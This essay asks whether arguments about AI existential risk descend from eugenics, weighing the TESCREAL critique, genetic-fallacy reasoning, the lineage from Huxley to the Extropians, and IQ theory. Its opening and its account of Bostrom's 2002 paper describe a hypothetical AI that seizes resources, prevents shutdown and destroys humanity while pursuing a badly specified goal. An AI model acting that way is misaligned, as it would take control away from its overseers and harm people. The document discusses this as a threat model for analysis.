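# Do arguments about AI existential risk resemble statistics or race science in their origins?

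## The charge and four tests of an idea's origins

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of work, but nobody yet has a dependable way to make such a system pursue the goals its designers intended. A capable system with some other goal would do better at it by gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off. If it succeeded, people might have no second chance to correct the mistake. As the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic, sums up the argument in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, humans would be material that the system could use for something else, even if it didn't hate them.

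Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to this idea's origins. Eugenics was the programme of improving a human population by influencing who has children. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use science and technology to go beyond their biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was a eugenicist, and transhumanists wrote much of the early literature on AI existential risk. Gebru and Torres group transhumanism with six neighbouring movements in a single bundle, which they call TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a short web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the framework behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what human minds do, is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". It adds that eugenicists' attitudes, including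 racism and ableism, remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use talk of safety to escape accountability.

Strictly, that is a charge against people who want to build AGI, not against the warning that AGI might kill everyone. Torres invites readers to connect the two by advising them to look under the hood whenever someone mentions existential risk. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls this the genetic fallacy, since having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make anyone a eugenicist. Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres's picture of transhumanists commits the fallacy of composition, which means treating what holds for some members of a class as if it held for the whole class. Both replies seem fair, but neither settles whether this particular ancestry matters. To judge that, it helps to look at two older ideas that eugenicists also promoted and that had very different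 outcomes.

### Statistics and race science

Francis Galton, the English polymath who coined the word eugenics in 1883, wanted to know how much children inherit from their parents. In 1886 he published the heights of 928 adult children of 205 pairs of parents. The children of unusually tall parents were also tall, but on average they exceeded the general mean by only about two thirds as much as their parents did. He called this regression. His follower Karl Pearson gave the correlation coefficient its standard formula in 1896, and in 1911 became the first professor of eugenics at University College London, a post Galton had endowed. Pearson applied his statistical methods to eugenics. In 1925, in the first volume of his journal *Annals of Eugenics*, he and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish immigrant children in London, which concluded that the immigrants were on average somewhat inferior,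 in body and mind, to the native population.

None of that is in the formula. If x and y are two measurements of each person, each counted from its average, the usual way to predict y from x with a straight line is to choose the slope b that makes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − bx)², as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = Σxy / Σx². Pearson's correlation, r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²), puts the same numerator on a scale from −1 to 1. Anyone with school calculus can redo this and will get the same r from the same data, whatever they think of Pearson.

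Some scholars think this understates how much eugenics shaped statistics. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981), examined a quarrel between Pearson and his former assistant Udny Yule about how to measure association between categories, such as vaccinated or not and dead or alive. Pearson's coefficient assumed that a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped distribution lay behind the categories. That assumption let him compare the inheritance of eye colour, or of mental ability, with the inheritance of height. Yule's coefficient did not need it, and he pointed out that people who have died of smallpox are all equally dead. MacKenzie traced Pearson's preference to his eugenic programme. Aubrey Clayton, in *Bernoulli's Fallacy* (2021), argued that the founders' wish to make eugenics seem objective shaped habits of significance testing that researchers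 still have. This is a minority view, but it has some merit. Founders' aims can influence the choice of a measure even when the arithmetic is correct. The g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, is a harder case of the same problem. In the smallpox quarrel, statistics could be corrected because Yule was able to identify Pearson's assumption and do without it.

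Race science was the attempt to show that humans fall into biological races ranked by inborn ability. It needed races with real boundaries and a ranking that followed from the measurements, but measured human variation supports neither. Skin colour, blood groups and skull shape change gradually across the map and do not change together, so the boundaries depend on which trait one picks. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated, mostly from blood groups and blood proteins, that about 85% of human genetic diversity lies among people within the same population and only about 6% between the groups customarily called races. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards objected in 2003 that one can still sort most people by ancestry by combining many genes. He was right, but being able to identify people's ancestry does not support ranking them by ability.

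Eugenicists promoted both statistics, which survived, and race science, which collapsed, sometimes in the same journal. Knowing only that a newer idea has eugenicists in its past is therefore not enough to tell which of the two it resembles.

### The genetic fallacy and its limit

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, recounts that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction at about the same time, between how someone discovers a theory and what justifies it. He was writing in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, and he seems to have had a practical motive, because the Nazis were condemning theories, including his own, as Jewish in origin. This history is a reason for caution about any argument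 from an idea's origins, since the physicists who rejected relativity because Einstein was Jewish were wrong.

Still, an idea's origins sometimes matter. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, contrasts two cases. Someone has suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Kahane argues that even if this were true, a critic would still have to find something wrong with Marx's reasons. But if a person forms a belief by tossing a coin, she has no justification for keeping it once she learns how she got it, because the toss has no connection with the truth. A debunking argument therefore needs a causal premise, that a certain process explains why the person holds the belief, and an epistemic premise, that this process does not track the truth. Together they remove the person's justification without showing that the belief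 is false, and the same kind of argument may apply to people on both sides of a dispute.

The causal premise requires that a distorting process produced the belief and that good reasons played no part. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that does not undermine relativity. Kahane also allows that a person may come to a belief for bad reasons and later hold it for good ones. A critic of AI existential risk therefore has to show more than that some writer met the idea on a transhumanist mailing list. The critic has to show that the writer would have held it whatever the arguments were, and that no better support has turned up since.

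*You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with a case that contrasts with the coin. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it. So whether "You just believe that because…" is an objection depends on the cause that follows.

It is disputed whether anyone can turn these cases into a general principle. Srinivasan, who counts herself and White among the doubters, thinks the debunker tends to argue in a circle. To call someone's way of forming beliefs unreliable, he must first describe it, and his description usually assumes the verdict. Her example is her own feminism. An opponent might describe her method as believing what her political education taught her, while she would describe it as reflecting on the experience of women. The same thing can easily happen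 with AI. A critic says that the worriers absorbed the fantasies of a subculture, the worriers say that they thought through what a powerful optimising machine would do, and neither description is neutral. Srinivasan adds that the debunker's own principles about knowledge also come from a particular upbringing, so the argument threatens to undermine itself.

She still finds genealogy useful, because the history of an idea can show what people do with it and whose power it helps to maintain, whether or not the idea is true. DAIR's complaint about safety talk and accountability is largely of this kind. The complaint may well be right, but it could be right even if the danger is real, so it cannot replace an assessment of the danger.

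### A source that would say it either way

Part of the difficulty goes away if one asks how much hearing the believer's claim should change a third party's view, instead of whether the believer is justified. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability that a source would assert a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would assert it if it were false. The third party's odds on the claim after hearing it should equal their prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

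Suppose a town's residents think there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that their dam is unsafe. Three people might tell them it is unsafe: a salesman who says so about every dam, a consultant who would earn money from the repair but does inspect the wall, and an engineer who drills into the concrete and tests it.

| Who says "unsafe" | Would say so if the dam is unsafe | Would say so if it is sound | Likelihood ratio | Chance the dam is unsafe, after hearing it |
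|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Consultant | 95% | 60% | about 1.6 | about 15% |
| Engineer | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

The salesman's claim should not change anyone's view of the dam. (Kahane's coin-tosser is in the same position, with 50% in both columns.) The dam is exactly as likely to be unsafe as it was before the salesman spoke. People who discredit a source often forget this and come away believing the opposite of what the source claimed.

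The consultant is the more realistic case, since most interested parties respond to the facts a little. If he inspects the dam and says it is sound, that is strong evidence, because he would say so about only 5% of unsafe dams but 40% of sound ones. That ratio of 1 to 8 lowers the chance that the dam is unsafe to between 1% and 2%.

If a second engineer drills her own samples and agrees with the first, the town can multiply the odds by 9 again, which raises the chance from 50% to 90%. If she only repeats the first engineer's report, her agreement adds nothing, and neither would a hundred more people repeating it.

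The salesman could also hand over his concrete samples for the town to test in a laboratory. His motives would then mostly stop mattering. He may have chosen which samples to give them, though, so the townspeople would be wise to drill a few of their own.

The percentages are the weak point. A town can estimate them from the engineer's record on other dams, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. For AI existential risk, we have to look for other signs that the people making a claim could have found out that they were wrong.

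### The four tests

Four tests look for such signs. They help assess how much a claim depends on the people who first made it, but none of them can show whether the claim is true.

A claim or method passes the separability test if people can state it, use it and check it without relying on its founders' aims. Correlation passes, since the derivation above mentions neither race nor breeding, and epidemiologists use it every day for purposes Galton never had. Racial typology fails because its types were meant to rank people. Researchers who measure people without ranking them find gradual variation and traces of ancestry, which give no basis for a ranking.

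The independence test is whether people without the founders' commitments reached the claim from their own evidence. Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence bears on a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. People who share an assumption rarely notice it, so science depends on criticism from those who don't. The French physicist Auguste Bravais had worked out much of the mathematics of correlation in 1846 while studying errors of position, and Adrien-Marie Legendre had published the method of least squares in 1805 for the orbits of comets. Typology seemed to have wide agreement because it had supporters in many countries, but they already assumed that races could be ranked. Anténor Firmin, a Haitian scholar in Paris who did not share that assumption, examined the same sort of skull tables and in 1885 published a book arguing that the races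 are equal.

A claim fails the bias test if belief in it rests on judgments that wishes or interests could sway and that no result corrects. Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, given the consequences of a mistake, but may never serve as a reason to believe something. This distinction is hard to enforce in practice. Douglas had earlier described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver from a dioxin study and counted different numbers of tumours. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that people often reject a report by attributing bias to whoever made it. As his title suggests, both critics of AI existential risk and believers in it should consider their own biases too.

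With correlation, a researcher's wishes can affect which data they collect and how they interpret the result, but a second person with the same numbers can catch a wrong calculation. Racial typology is more instructive because measurement was not its main problem. Stephen Jay Gould accused the American skull collector Samuel Morton of unconsciously skewing his figures, but when Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured nearly half of the skulls in 2011, they found Morton's measurements mostly sound. The bias was in sorting skulls into types and treating size as a measure of intellect. Evidence could not correct this bias, because when a person failed to match a type, typologists attributed the mismatch to mixed ancestry.

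The values test is whether the claim itself, and not only its use, contains a contested value judgment. Containing one is not always a fault. "This water is unsafe to drink" combines a measurement with a view about how much illness is acceptable, and people can argue about each separately. In "Uses of Value Judgments in Science" (2004), Elizabeth Anderson argues that the fault lies in letting values fix the answer in advance. In her example, researchers who assume that divorce is simply a loss will look for damage and find it, whereas a team that leaves the question open can find damage, benefit or both. A correlation of 0.5 between the heights of parents and children contains no value judgment. "Higher race" and "lower race" contain a judgment of worth, and typologists never specified a measurement that would have made them withdraw it.

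## Julian Huxley and the claimed descent of AI risk from eugenics

In their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, April 2024), Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. Galton started the first, in which governments often used forced sterilisation. The second began when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people directly, and its supporters usually leave the choice to individuals or parents. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as second-wave eugenics and argue that the other six movements in the bundle grew out of it or alongside it.

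Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. It was libertarian and took shape in California around 1990. Singularitarians expect machines that improve themselves to cause a sudden break in human history, which they call the Singularity. Cosmists want our descendants to spread through space and re-engineer it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also popularised the term AGI, wrote their manifesto. Rationalists are the community that formed around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can by using evidence and calculation. Longtermists hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

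Gebru and Torres treat these movements as one bundle because they share transhumanism as an ancestor, involve some of the same people, and consist mostly of people who expect advanced technology to bring either utopia or catastrophe. They also find a preoccupation with IQ across the bundle. One of their examples, according to a summary by Globaia, a group that makes science visualisations, is a metric that the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested for scoring people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and nobody with an IQ below 120 could have gained any. That is an unpleasant way to value people, but it has no bearing on what a machine would do.

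They do not claim that everyone in one of the movements believes everything in the others, and they accept that many people who work on AI don't know about the connection. They criticize the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. In the abstract, they also make an argument unrelated to ancestry, that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group critical of human genetic modification, reposted the abstract.

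*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness and AI safety, connects the AI safety movement itself to second-wave eugenics. It adds that the threat of apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to develop AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. The second claim has some support, since people who worried about AI founded or funded several of the leading companies. But people can respond badly to a real danger, so their conduct is weak evidence about whether they are right to worry.

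### Huxley's eugenics

The claimed descent runs through Julian Huxley, a committed eugenicist for most of his life. He was vice-president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962, and he twice gave its Galton Lecture. In the first, in 1936, he argued that nobody could compare the inborn abilities of social classes until their living conditions were more equal. He also worried that the poorest people were having too many children, and considered making long unemployment a ground for sterilisation.

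Huxley's views on race changed more than his views on eugenics. In 1924, after travelling in the United States, he wrote in *The Spectator* that the minds of Black and white people differed as much as their bodies. In *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon attacked Nazi race theory and proposed replacing the word "race" with "ethnic group" for human groups. Ashley Montagu later used criticisms from Huxley and other scientists in revising UNESCO's 1950 statement against racism. Huxley gave up much of race science but continued to support eugenics, which for him came to be about class, disease and measured intelligence.

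In 1946, a year after the Nazi sterilisation courts closed, Huxley became the first director-general of UNESCO and wrote a pamphlet about its purpose. He conceded that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he still wanted UNESCO to examine the question and inform the public, so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

Huxley's second Galton Lecture, in 1962, shows that Gebru and Torres's two waves overlapped. He proposed that couples might volunteer to conceive with sperm from donors of outstanding ability, which is close to the second-wave idea of parental choice. But for what he called the social problem group, he compared limiting births to controlling infectious disease and saw no reason to rule out compulsory or semi-compulsory measures. At a London symposium that year, he warned that civilisation was becoming dysgenic,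 meaning that people with supposedly worse genes were having more children than others.

Contrary to Globaia's summary, Huxley developed transhumanism before he was president of the Eugenics Society. Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, finds that he first sketched the idea in February 1951, calling it a new religion for the future, and used the sketch in a public lecture that year. He published the essay "Transhumanism" in a collection in 1957, two years before he became president. This does little to clear Huxley, who had been a eugenicist for decades by then, but it means the essay should be judged by its contents and not by an office he held later.

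The essay is short and rather vague. Huxley writes that humanity has found itself in charge of evolution on Earth without being asked. He wants people to explore their own possibilities, and he calls the belief that they can do so transhumanism, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He says that societies should aim for quality of people rather than mere quantity, which echoes his support for eugenics, but the policy he draws from it is to slow world population growth. He does not mention intelligent machines.

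### Who first used the word

Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism", but the historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak reported in 2015 that W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian lawyer and philosopher, had used it before him, in 1940. Lighthall was writing about cosmic evolution and drew on St Paul and on Dante, who had made up the Italian verb *trasumanar* for passing beyond the human. The idea was therefore partly religious in its earliest known use, and Huxley kept some of that when he spoke of a new religion.

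Transhumanists were careless about this history. "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring their ideas into universities, quotes Huxley's definition of transhumanism but dates it to 1927, thirty years too early. It introduces Huxley as the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund without mentioning the Eugenics Society, and critics can fairly call this portrait flattering. The wrong date also suggests that Bostrom did not learn his transhumanism from Huxley's books, but found an eminent forerunner afterwards.

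### From Huxley to the Extropians

The modern transhumanist movement began with Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California. In 1988 he started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, and the Extropy Institute grew out of it. They used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, as a measure of a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. In a 1990 essay More defined transhumanism as a philosophy of using science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its current human form.

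In "The Overhuman in the Transhuman" (2010), More wrote that Friedrich Nietzsche had influenced him directly, and that he discovered Huxley's earlier use of the word "transhumanism" only after introducing it himself. More has an interest in the matter, and he may have forgotten where he first saw the word. But he wrote this more than ten years before anyone used the term TESCREAL, and in an argument about Nietzsche, so he seems to have had little reason to hide a debt to Huxley.

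Dunér's research fits this account fairly well. She finds that present-day transhumanists seldom discuss Huxley at length when they tell their own history. She dates their movement from the mid-1970s and treats it as a new version, which she calls transhumanism 2.0. Her working hypothesis is still that it continues Huxley's version. She thinks his vision became a "sociotechnical imaginary", roughly a picture of the future that many people share and act on. Both versions hold that humans can and should direct their own evolution. That belief can spread through science fiction, popular biology and conversation among people who have never read Huxley, who first put it into words. Her evidence therefore supports a similarity of ideas more than it supports Huxley's influence on More.

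The two men also had different politics. Huxley believed in planning by experts and in 1934 published *If I Were Dictator*. More's Extropians believed in "spontaneous order", a phrase they took from the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, and wanted governments to leave people alone. A national programme to decide who should have children would have appalled most of them.

Critics could reply that people who have never read a eugenicist can still reinvent eugenics. That seems right, and some of the evidence is ugly. Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages from the Extropians' mailing list in which, according to Globaia, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, while other members feared that journalists would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists and racists. Bostrom was one of those whose messages from that year later became notorious. But if the objection is that Extropians held eugenic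 views of their own, Huxley hardly matters to it, and the critic should show which of those views are part of the argument about AI.

The connection between Huxley and the Extropians consists of the word "transhumanism" and a broad aspiration. Max More was a child when Huxley died in 1975. Nobody seems to have found a person or organisation that carried the programme from the Eugenics Society to the Extropy Institute.

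### From the Extropians to the AI risk literature

The connection between the Extropians and the early writers on AI risk is much better documented. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) recounts in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that Bostrom joined the Extropians' mailing list as a graduate student. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and began to restate transhumanist ideas for analytic philosophers. His 2002 paper introducing the term "existential risk" appeared in a journal that the Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Here the people, the institutions and some of the vocabulary are the same. Dunér adds that transhumanist ideas inspired the founding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

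Crary complains that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the philosophers who popularized longtermism, do not say that the views behind it had circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier. If she is right, readers may have thought that Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill reached their views independently, when it is closer to the truth that Bostrom persuaded the other two.

Yudkowsky was also on the Extropians' list in the 1990s, as a teenager. In 2000 he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference the institute ran.

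Yudkowsky's institute was founded to bring about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and do it. In essays from 2008 he described how he came to see this assumption as a mistake. He concluded that a machine could be extremely good at achieving goals without its goals being good ones. This is the central idea of the AI risk argument, and he reached it by giving up a hope he had held as an Extropian. "Dynamic optimism" was one of the Extropians' official principles, and it is hard to reconcile with a prediction that their favourite technology would by default kill everyone.

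This makes it harder to explain the warning as something the subculture simply handed down. Yudkowsky is still not a neutral judge, because he has since spent his career on the problem and his reputation is tied to it.

Bostrom's 2002 paper is the clearest place to look for a shared argument, since it contains an idea from eugenics and a warning about AI a few pages apart. Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among possible existential risks. He wrote that an advanced society may need enough very talented people, and that in some places such people were having fewer children, so humanity might over a long period evolve to be more fertile and less intelligent. Huxley had the same worry in 1962. Gebru and Torres are right to point this out, and the passage would be hard to explain without the eugenic tradition. But Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and that genetic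 change is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first.

The paper also describes a superintelligence that destroys humanity because its makers gave it the wrong goal. In Bostrom's example, a person asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person.

The two arguments have different premises. The dysgenic one requires that differences in intelligence between people are largely inherited, that the less intelligent have more children, and that this lasts for many generations. The AI scenario requires that a machine can be very capable, that its makers can specify its goal badly, and that more resources would help it reach the goal. A person can reject every premise of the dysgenic argument and still accept every premise of the AI scenario. Deleting the paper's passage on dysgenic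 pressures would not require any change to its passage on superintelligence.

Both appear under the same heading, however, because Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of humanity's potential. His idea of potential is a matter of values, and the transhumanist influence is probably stronger there. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good warned about machines before Bostrom did, decades before the Extropians existed.

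### The replies to Gebru and Torres

Most replies criticize the bundling. The writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Brennan grants that the acronym has some use, though, because both men assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look like a single party to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

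Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Brennan says it is not unusual for an effective altruist to accept the arguments about AI and reject transhumanism. If people who do not want to transcend humanity find the argument about AI convincing, the argument cannot depend on that desire. Brennan gives no numbers, though, and people can absorb an assumption from a community without accepting its stated beliefs.

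In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a social democrat who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, compare the TESCREAL critique to a conspiracy theory. They defend a left-wing tradition of hope in technology, which the critique leaves out when it traces a single line back to eugenics. They have a point about the politics, but left-wing origins don't rule out a link to eugenics. J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller were both socialists who looked forward to the technological transformation of humanity, and both were interested in eugenics. *Against Contractionism*, an essay in Mindplex, a magazine friendly to transhumanism, makes the more familiar complaint that the TESCREAL label attributes the worst views of a few people to everyone who holds some of the ideas. It likens this to treating any atheist as if he were Stalin.

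Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, is more interesting because he is not defending the people who worry about AI. He suspects that extinction by superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat that takes attention from threats with better evidence. Replying to a 2025 article by Torres, he objects that Torres uses the word "eugenics" to make opponents look reprehensible before examining what they think. His example is an article he wrote with Andrea Lavazza, which asked what humans should do if extinction were imminent and unavoidable. It suggested that leaving behind silicon successors with some of our values might be better than doing nothing. Torres cited it in a note objecting to "digital eugenics". Elsewhere, Torres had described digital eugenicists as people who want to eliminate biology altogether, which Vilaça and Lavazza did not propose.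 Vilaça has a personal stake here, but the mismatch between that description and his article seems real. He also notes that Torres's 2025 article used two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanists.

Gebru and Torres had anticipated part of this in 2024, when they said that not everyone holds all seven sets of beliefs. Torres has another answer to the point about Yudkowsky and Andreessen. In a line that DAIR quotes, Torres compares effective altruists with effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and writes that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". On this view, the two camps disagree only about how dangerous it is to pursue that future. That may be true of their leaders, but the whole question of AI existential risk is how dangerous the pursuit is, and a shared vision of the future does not settle it.

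Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, written after the 2024 paper, broadens the claim by describing a single "TESCREAL movement" that dates to the early 1990s, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. According to its summary, the movement holds that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while ensuring that its builders can control it. This describes some company founders well, but not Yudkowsky, the person in the bundle most closely identified with the claim that AGI will kill everyone.

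Torres is also an unusual critic because they once belonged to the community they criticise. In an interview with R. U. Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalls being very critical of transhumanism when they first came across it in the mid-2000s. They later became a longtermist, and their CV lists visits to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2019. They are a good witness about the community because they know its people and texts well. Torres still shares some of its concern about AI, and Brennan points out that Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. If the fear of AI were only a symptom of transhumanism, it would probably have faded when Torres gave transhumanism up.

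### If every link holds

Suppose that Max More took his philosophy from Huxley and forgot he had, that the Extropians passed it on to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that everyone who now writes about AI risk learned it from those two. The argument about AI would still be less closely connected to eugenics than correlation was through Pearson. Statisticians still use correlation, so such a connection isn't enough by itself to discredit the argument about AI.

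A shared origin would still affect how much weight to give some people's agreement. If Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Ord and MacAskill all drew on the same small community, their four endorsements should count for little more than one. The same applies to surveys in which many respondents come from that community. In the worst case, its members would have predicted catastrophe whatever the facts were. Their predictions would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and an outsider should ignore them and rely on the arguments and experiments themselves, along with the conclusions of people outside the community.

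The lineage would also help a critic find inherited premises. The middle steps of the argument about AI, from a wrong goal to a machine that resists control, concern how optimising systems behave, and it is hard to see what a eugenicist could have contributed to them. The first and last premises, that machines could become more capable than people and that the loss would be permanent, are more open to such influence. If "more capable" tacitly means "higher on the scale that IQ tests measure", the argument may have inherited a mistake about intelligence. If "permanent loss" means the loss of a posthuman future, the argument has inherited a transhumanist idea of what is worth having.

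Descent from eugenics could also explain why some dangers receive attention and others do not. *Whose Safety?* argues that the rules companies use to decide when a risk obliges them to act leave out harms to Black and other marginalised people. If so, this is a serious failing, and the field's social history is probably part of the reason. A company could correct it by adding those harms to its rules, and it would still have just as much reason to ask whether its systems might escape control.

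## Does AI risk borrow its idea of intelligence from IQ theory?

Anyone who warns that AI may become more intelligent than people needs some idea of what "more intelligent" means. Psychologists, several of them eugenicists, had developed such an idea before electronic computers existed. If the argument about AI depends on their idea, its critics have a stronger case than Julian Huxley's career gives them.

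### What the g factor is

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even subjects as different as classics and mathematics. He proposed that a single quantity, g, contributes to every score. In his model a person's score on a test is x = a·g + e, where a is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on g) and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If the scores are standardized and the e terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

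Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two should correlate at 0.72, the first and third at 0.63, and the second and third at 0.56. A researcher who sees only the correlations can work backwards to the loadings. Here 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of the first test's loading. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings to explain them, so the correlations can fail to fit the model. Human scores usually fit it only roughly, because some tests share more than g. Later psychologists therefore placed broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, between g and the individual tests. The best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

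A common shortcut is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this sum, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test scores. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, its share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is 55% for ten tests that correlate at 0.5. Any set of tests with positive correlations will produce a component like this, whatever makes them correlate.

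The cause is therefore a separate question. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears if each test draws on many small, unrelated mental processes and any two tests happen to share some of them. Others have suggested that separate abilities help one another grow during childhood; for example, reading improves vocabulary. Neither explanation involves a single "general intelligence" in the brain that causes the scores.

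People often confuse three claims about g. The first, that the factor exists in human test scores, is about as well established as anything in psychology. The second is that g is heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for much of the variation between people in a particular population. Twin studies put the figure at roughly half or more in adults. The third, that differences in average score between racial groups are genetic, is a much stronger claim and doesn't follow from the other two. Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with seeds from one mixed sack, some planted in good soil and some in poor. All the variation in height within each plot is genetic because the soil there is uniform, but the gap between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

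Only the claims about heritability and group differences are hereditarian. Anyone can extract the general factor from a set of test scores without believing either claim, although choosing the tests still requires judging which abilities matter.

### What the AI literature took from psychology

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which argued that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 showed the beginnings of general intelligence. They took their definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement signed by 52 researchers and published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted it in response to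 criticism of *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray suggested that genes probably play some part in the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans. She and several other signatories had received grants from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation set up in 1937 with eugenic aims.

After critics pointed this out, the Microsoft researchers removed the quotation and the citation. The revised paper uses an informal definition that concentrates on reasoning, planning and learning from experience, which are all on the 1994 list. The borrowing was careless, but nothing in the paper depended on it, so the researchers did not have to change their experiments, such as asking GPT-4 to write code that draws a unicorn.

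Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has borrowed more deliberately. He led *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper that defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. As Krakauer notes, the paper bases its framework on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It needed the theory's catalogue of human abilities, which would serve the same purpose even if none of those abilities were heritable.

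Bostrom's case is worse. In 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student in London, he wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are more stupid than white people, and that he believed it. He explained that he meant average IQ, then used a racial slur to illustrate how listeners would take such a remark. Torres found the email in 2022, and in January 2023 Bostrom published it himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He also said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Critics reasonably complained that he had apologised more clearly for the words than for the claim. Torres's article for Truthdig on longtermism and eugenics starts from this email.

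After the email, Bostrom wrote about human intelligence in a 2014 paper on embryo selection with Carl Shulman, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by creating several embryos and choosing the one with the most promising genes. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. If half of that variance comes from genetic effects that add up, and half of that genetic variance is between siblings, the genetic differences among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of two embryos is then on average about 4 points above the couple's mean, the best of ten about 11.5, and the best of a hundred about 19.

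These numbers depend on reading all the relevant genes correctly. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that, with the genetic predictors then available, choosing among about ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points. The proposal fits Gebru and Torres's description of second-wave eugenics well. It requires IQ to be heritable, but it doesn't rely on genetic differences between groups.

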